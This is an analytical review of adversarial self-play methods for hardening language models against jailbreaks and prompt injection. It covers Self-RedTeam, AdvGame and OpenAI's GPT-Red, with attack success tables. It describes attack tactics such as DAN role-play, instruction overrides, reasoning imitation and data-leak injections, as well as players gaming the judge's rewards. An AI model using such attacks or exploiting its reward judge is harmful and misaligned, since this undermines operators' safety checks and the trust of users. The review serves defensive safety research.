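In Self-RedTeam, a method by Liu and colleagues, a single model writes attacks and responds to them. In each role, it first reasons where the other role cannot see. They applied the method to five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained an attacker against a frozen defender and a defender on a fixed set of attack prompts.

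The attacker with a frozen defender kept succeeding, but its attacks varied little. When GPT-4o sorted them into 35 known tactics, 86.3% used the same one. Many were about disinformation campaigns, regardless of the original request. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks, and the effective number of tactics, a count that gives rare tactics less weight, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 with the frozen defender.

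Game theory predicts a difference like this, because one good tactic is enough against an opponent that never changes. The spread is also evidence against the simplest form of cycling, in which the attacker uses only one tactic until it stops working and then moves to the next, since such an attacker would show little variety at any given moment. The attacker could still be cycling in a milder way, using several tactics at once while their shares rise and fall.

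The defender trained on fixed prompts clearly overfit. During training, it quickly approached perfect harmlessness and handled refusals better than the self-play defender, but the self-play defender did better in outside tests. The table shows attack success rates for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of ready-made jailbreaks. One set, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), contains prompts that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over GPT-4o's on ordinary instructions.

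| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Without the ordinary conversations, self-play roughly halves the attack success rate on WildJailbreak compared with training the defender alone, but both methods make the model much worse at everyday tasks. Adding the conversations restores performance on these tasks but reduces robustness somewhat, and self-play's advantage on DAN disappears. Self-play also generates about 50% more training samples, so part of its remaining lead may come from more data rather than a better opponent.

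Attacks that adapt to the finished model were harder to resist. PAIR, which rewords requests, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model after self-play, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, in which several models plan a whole conversation, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam's attacker gets only one message per game, so its defender never trains against attacks that span several turns.

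### One model in two roles

Sharing weights between the two roles could itself make an attacker stall, as La Malfa and colleagues argue from the form of the training update. The effect depends on two gradients, $g_D$, which improves the model's answers, and $g_A$, which improves its attacks. A small training step of size $\eta$ along $g_D$ changes the model's payoff as an attacker, through the prompts it writes, by approximately

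$$\eta\,\langle g_A,\,g_D\rangle.$$

If the product is negative, each improvement in the defender makes the model a worse attacker, so the success rate could fall without the defender becoming safe.

La Malfa and colleagues don't report the product for any training run, although it would be easy to log. The product could also be positive, since knowing what makes a request dangerous might help with both disguising and spotting one.

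Their experiments test the consequences instead. They freeze the shared Qwen model and give each role its own adapter, then compare the resulting attackers and defenders with those from Self-RedTeam. Each entry in the table is the success rate on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| Match | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate-adapter attacker against the original model | 35% | 24% |
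| Shared-weight attacker against the original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate-adapter attacker against the shared-weight defender | 17% | 18% |
| Shared-weight attacker against the separate-adapter defender | 6% | 6% |

The shared-weight attackers are clearly weaker against the original model, as expected from the argument. At the smaller size, another reason is that the shared-weight attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of writing the prompt, according to GPT-5.4's review of the transcripts.

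Matches between the two methods reflect the strength of both the attacker and the defender, so they don't by themselves show that the shared-weight defender is markedly more permissive, as La Malfa and colleagues conclude. At 7 billion parameters, the separate-adapter attacker succeeds 24% of the time against the original model and 18% against the shared-weight defender, a loss of a quarter. The shared-weight attacker succeeds 9% of the time against the original model and 6% against the separate-adapter defender, a loss of a third. At 3 billion parameters, the losses are about a half and two thirds, respectively. By this measure the defenders are fairly close, and much of the gap comes from the attackers. The counts are also small, as the drop from 9% to 6% amounts to three requests.

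The tournament leaves out matches between each attacker and its own defender. If the shared-weight attacker had rarely succeeded against its own defender while the outside attacker succeeded 18% of the time, that would have been direct evidence that the shared-weight attacker had stalled.

Separate adapters offer less benefit against ready-made jailbreaks as model size increases. At 3 billion parameters, HarmBench attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time against the shared-weight model and 8.8% against the one with separate adapters. At 7 billion, both rates were 15.6%, and at 14 billion the shared-weight model did better, with 5.6% compared with 9.3%. A larger network may have more room for two conflicting roles. But the two methods also train different numbers of weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

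Training can also break down. In one run with larger adapters, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 90.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest after 50 steps. After 100 steps it answered only 3.2% of them, and the attack success rate on HarmBench had risen to 98.4%. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models typically print a string of exclamation marks, so the judge was probably counting nonsense as harmful, and the attack success rate alone would have made the collapse look like a win for the attacker.

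### Two models that learn together

AdvGame, a method from Paulus and colleagues, trains the attacker and defender as separate models to avoid the problem of shared weights. The attacker writes two versions of each seed request, and the defender gives two answers to each version. A judge picks the better answer to each version and then the more successful of the two attacks. Both models learn from these choices through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text.

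A separate attacker only works if it will write adversarial prompts. The safety-trained Llama refused to, so Paulus and colleagues used a version with its refusals removed.

They then attacked the finished defenders with the rewording attacks PAIR and TAP and with GCG's suffix search. They also gave AdvGame's own attacker ten tries at each request. The original models are Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

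| Attack | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 15.9% | 9.7% |

These figures provide a rough check on whether the attacker stalled. On Qwen, neither PAIR nor TAP did better against the AdvGame defender than the attacker it had trained with. On Llama, TAP did only slightly better. So there is little sign that the trained attacker had fallen behind other attacks that reword a request. But PAIR and TAP are existing methods run with default settings. A new attacker trained from scratch against the finished defender would be a harder test, and Paulus and colleagues don't report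 one.

GCG succeeded more than twice as often as any of the rewording attacks against the AdvGame defender on Qwen. R2D2 had the opposite weakness, since it trained against suffixes and stopped GCG but not TAP. AdvGame's training contained no suffixes, but it still lowered GCG's success rate from 61.6% to 25.3%. Self-RedTeam's defender did just as well against GCG (23.4%), though it was far weaker against rewording. Training against a better attacker evidently made the defender more resistant to that attacker's kind of prompt but no more resistant to GCG.

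Paulus and colleagues set out to defend against readable attacks, so the result for GCG is no surprise. The results for DAN jailbreaks are harder to explain because those prompts are readable. On Qwen, AdvGame cut their success rate from 36.3% to 10.3%. On Llama, it cut the rate only from 49.3% to 42.0%, even though the rate for WildJailbreak attacks on the same model fell from 58.6% to 6.4%. Three other defenses, including latent adversarial training, held DAN to 1% or less on a closely related Llama model. The Llama attacker may never have written prompts like DAN during training, in which case the defender overfitted to the kinds of readable attack it did see.

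The defender can overfit on harmless requests too. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts structured like jailbreaks. After AdvGame training, the share of these that Qwen answered fell from 100% to 94.4%, while Llama's share fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Llama's compliance rose slightly on XSTest, where only the wording of the requests is alarming, so it did not become more cautious in general. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker Llama attacker that rarely managed to write harmless prompts of the harder kind. Self-RedTeam produced a similar gap between the two model families, which supports their explanation.

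### What AdvGame's gains depend on

Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. The attack success rates on Qwen were:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker that doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge that scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
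| No weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The frozen attacker in the third row learned the required output format but got no reward for successful attacks. It still wrote new prompts throughout the run, and those prompts were enough to produce most of the improvement. Letting the attacker learn changed the HarmBench result by only 0.4 percentage points, but it halved the remaining attack success rate on WildJailbreak.

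Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit from a learning attacker, but the defender in their comparison trained on a fixed dataset, so fresh prompts may account for part of the apparent effect of co-training. This would be expected if the defender has close to one best answer for every prompt. However, all three columns use ready-made jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on the defender that trained with a frozen attacker, and training against a learning opponent should matter most for those attacks.

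Weight averaging made a much bigger difference. AdvGame keeps a running average of each player's weights,

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=0.95\,\bar\theta_t+0.05\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the latest weights. The averaged copies generate all the prompts and answers for training, and the averaged defender is the model that comes out at the end. (The paper prints the formula with the two coefficients the other way round, which would average almost nothing. Since it calls 0.95 a decay rate, the version above is probably what Paulus and colleagues used.)

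With these numbers, the last 20 steps of a run of up to 1,000 get almost two thirds of the weight in the average. The theorems on no-regret learning don't cover such an average, so they can't explain why it should help.

Averaging the weights may help because the latest weights cycle around a good solution, which would put their average closer to it. Averaging could also help by smoothing out ordinary noise, as it does in training runs that have no opponent. Paulus and colleagues suggest only that training without averaging overfits to recent changes.

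Results from another version of AdvGame, which uses GRPO, make cycling look less likely. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of answers and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Its training curves fluctuated more than DPO's, so averaging should have helped if the players were cycling. Instead, averaging raised the attack success rate from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. GRPO works best on samples from the current model, while DPO tolerates samples from an older or averaged one, so whether averaging helps depends heavily on the learning algorithm.

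The ablation also changes both the source of the training data and the final model. Attacking the averaged and the latest weights from the same run would separate the two effects. Another useful test would be to remove the averaging from a run with a frozen attacker. A frozen attacker can't take part in a cycle, so if averaging helped just as much there, cycling would not explain the benefit.

The judge also matters because its rewards can be misleading. When it scored each answer separately instead of comparing two, both players' validation rewards looked better, yet attacks on the finished model succeeded three times as often on HarmBench. A smaller judge also produced higher rewards, which Paulus and colleagues took as a warning that the models were exploiting its weaknesses. A reward curve that rises smoothly and levels off may therefore show only that the players have learned what the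 judge rewards.

### Keeping the attacker honest

Wen and colleagues train the attacker and defender in turn. They found that an ordinary Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so an attacker that started from it would have stalled from the beginning. They therefore fine-tuned the attacker first, on examples of 20 rewriting strategies that spelled out the reasoning behind each rewrite. They report that the attacker later combined strategies in ways absent from those examples, and that the defender became safer without becoming less helpful.

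Their defender's reward has the same form as Self-RedTeam's, with $a$ for safety and $b$ for refusing or complying correctly. The attacker's reward is the negative of that total, plus a term for following the required format.

Whether a refusal counts as correct depends on the original seed request, but nothing in the reward makes the attacker keep the seed's meaning. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question, the defender earns $a-b$ for a helpful, safe answer and $a+b$ for a refusal, so it learns to refuse a harmless question. The attacker gains $2b$ when the defender answers rather than refuses, even though the answer contains nothing harmful.

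Self-RedTeam's reward for preserving the seed's intent guards against this. Even so, when Liu and colleagues trained the attacker alone, it became markedly less faithful to its seeds. An attacker's success rate can rise because its prompts have moved away from the seeds' subject, or fall because the attacker has stalled.

### An attacker with many opponents

OpenAI's GPT-Red is by far the largest of these attackers. Training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Its training focuses mostly on prompt injection and much less on requests that a model should refuse.

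In *GPT-Red*, a round of training begins with an ordinary task for an agent, such as searching files or writing code. The program chooses a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the agent leak private data. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting one, and only the submitted attack counts. If that attack breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker could not reach, the attacker earns no reward. Otherwise the defender continues from the point of the attack, and both sides learn from their rewards.

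The game is often not zero-sum, because the attacker is rewarded for reaching its goal and the defender for completing the original task. If the defender ignores the attacker's hidden instructions but fails at the task, neither gets a reward.

OpenAI studied how such training develops in smaller experiments, where an attacker tried to make a defender break its system or developer instructions. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist the current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker started with simple attempts to override the instructions and only later used more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning.

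A curve that goes up and down like this could come from cycling, but matches between checkpoints suggest steady progress instead. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every checkpoint of the defender, and the earliest attackers did poorly overall. The defender's robustness also climbed fairly steadily on tests outside the training set. But the attacker was still improving, so the two had not reached an equilibrium.

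GPT-Red's ability to test its drafts may explain part of this pattern. Suppose the toy attacker can try both suffixes and rewording on the model it faces and use whichever works better. This policy is a best response to every model, so the attacker never needs to change it. Its success rate is 0.6 against one specialist, 0.7 against the other, and 0.3 against the compromise model. The compromise is therefore the developers' best choice, but a defender that trains to completion on one batch of attacks can still alternate between the specialists.

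In self-play with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of strategies. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that a learning defender is enough to keep attacks varied. The difference may be due to the type of attack or the length of training, since their runs took only a few hours. Training only the attacker made it good against its one opponent but worse against others, which agrees with their results.

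OpenAI's solution was to use many defenders, each robust to different attacks. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness.

Some attacks exploited weaknesses in the scoring. One kind used unusual formatting or another language to create a case that the defender's rules did not cover, so a reasonable answer counted as a violation. An attack success rate that includes such cases overstates how badly the defender behaves.

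*GPT-Red* presents its method as self-play with defenders that learn at the same time, but the defenders it describes for the final run, which produced the GPT-Red model, are past OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.5. The evidence on dips and steady progress therefore comes from the small experiments, not the full-scale run.

There is better evidence that the final attacker, GPT-Red, is strong. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, it found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had. On ten tasks that involved stealing data, GPT-5.5 with the same tools matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

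### GPT-5.6 after training on generated attacks

To make GPT-5.6 more robust, OpenAI generated a set of attacks with GPT-Red and mixed them into the production model's reinforcement learning, rather than having the two models play a live game. It had done the same with weaker attackers since GPT-5.2. Attackers and models therefore adapt to each other from one release to the next, as new attackers train against old models and new models train on the resulting attacks.

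The developers tested in several ways whether GPT-5.6 had merely learned the attacks it saw. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each type of task and left software agents out of this part of the training entirely. During training, the share of held-out attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% on every test and reached 89% on the best. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models are several releases apart, so some of that gain may have come from other changes.

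This rules out overfitting to particular strings, and the results for software agents suggest that the training carries over to new kinds of tasks. The model could still have overfit to GPT-Red, which wrote most of the attacks on both sides of the split.

OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 directly in the competition scenarios, where it could, as usual, test drafts on the model first. On average, fewer than 4% of the attempts succeeded. None of the competition's original human-written attacks worked on GPT-5.6 after the developers corrected one grading error.

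The timing of these tests favors the defender. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could adjust individual attacks to GPT-5.6 but had not trained against it, and the human contestants had written their attacks for older models. When Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against their hardened Go program, the adversary won most of its games at moderate levels of search. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers against its newer models, and the success rate of the first one against an unchanged GPT-5.6 would be a much better estimate of how exploitable that model is.

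The results are also more informative about prompt injection than about refusals. A program can often check whether an injected instruction succeeded, for example by looking for a leaked password. For harmful requests, GPT-Red's training relies on a rubric that measures how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible, which brings back the problem of an unreliable judge. OpenAI lists such requests among the areas where GPT-Red has had less training, and all the robustness results it reports for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection.
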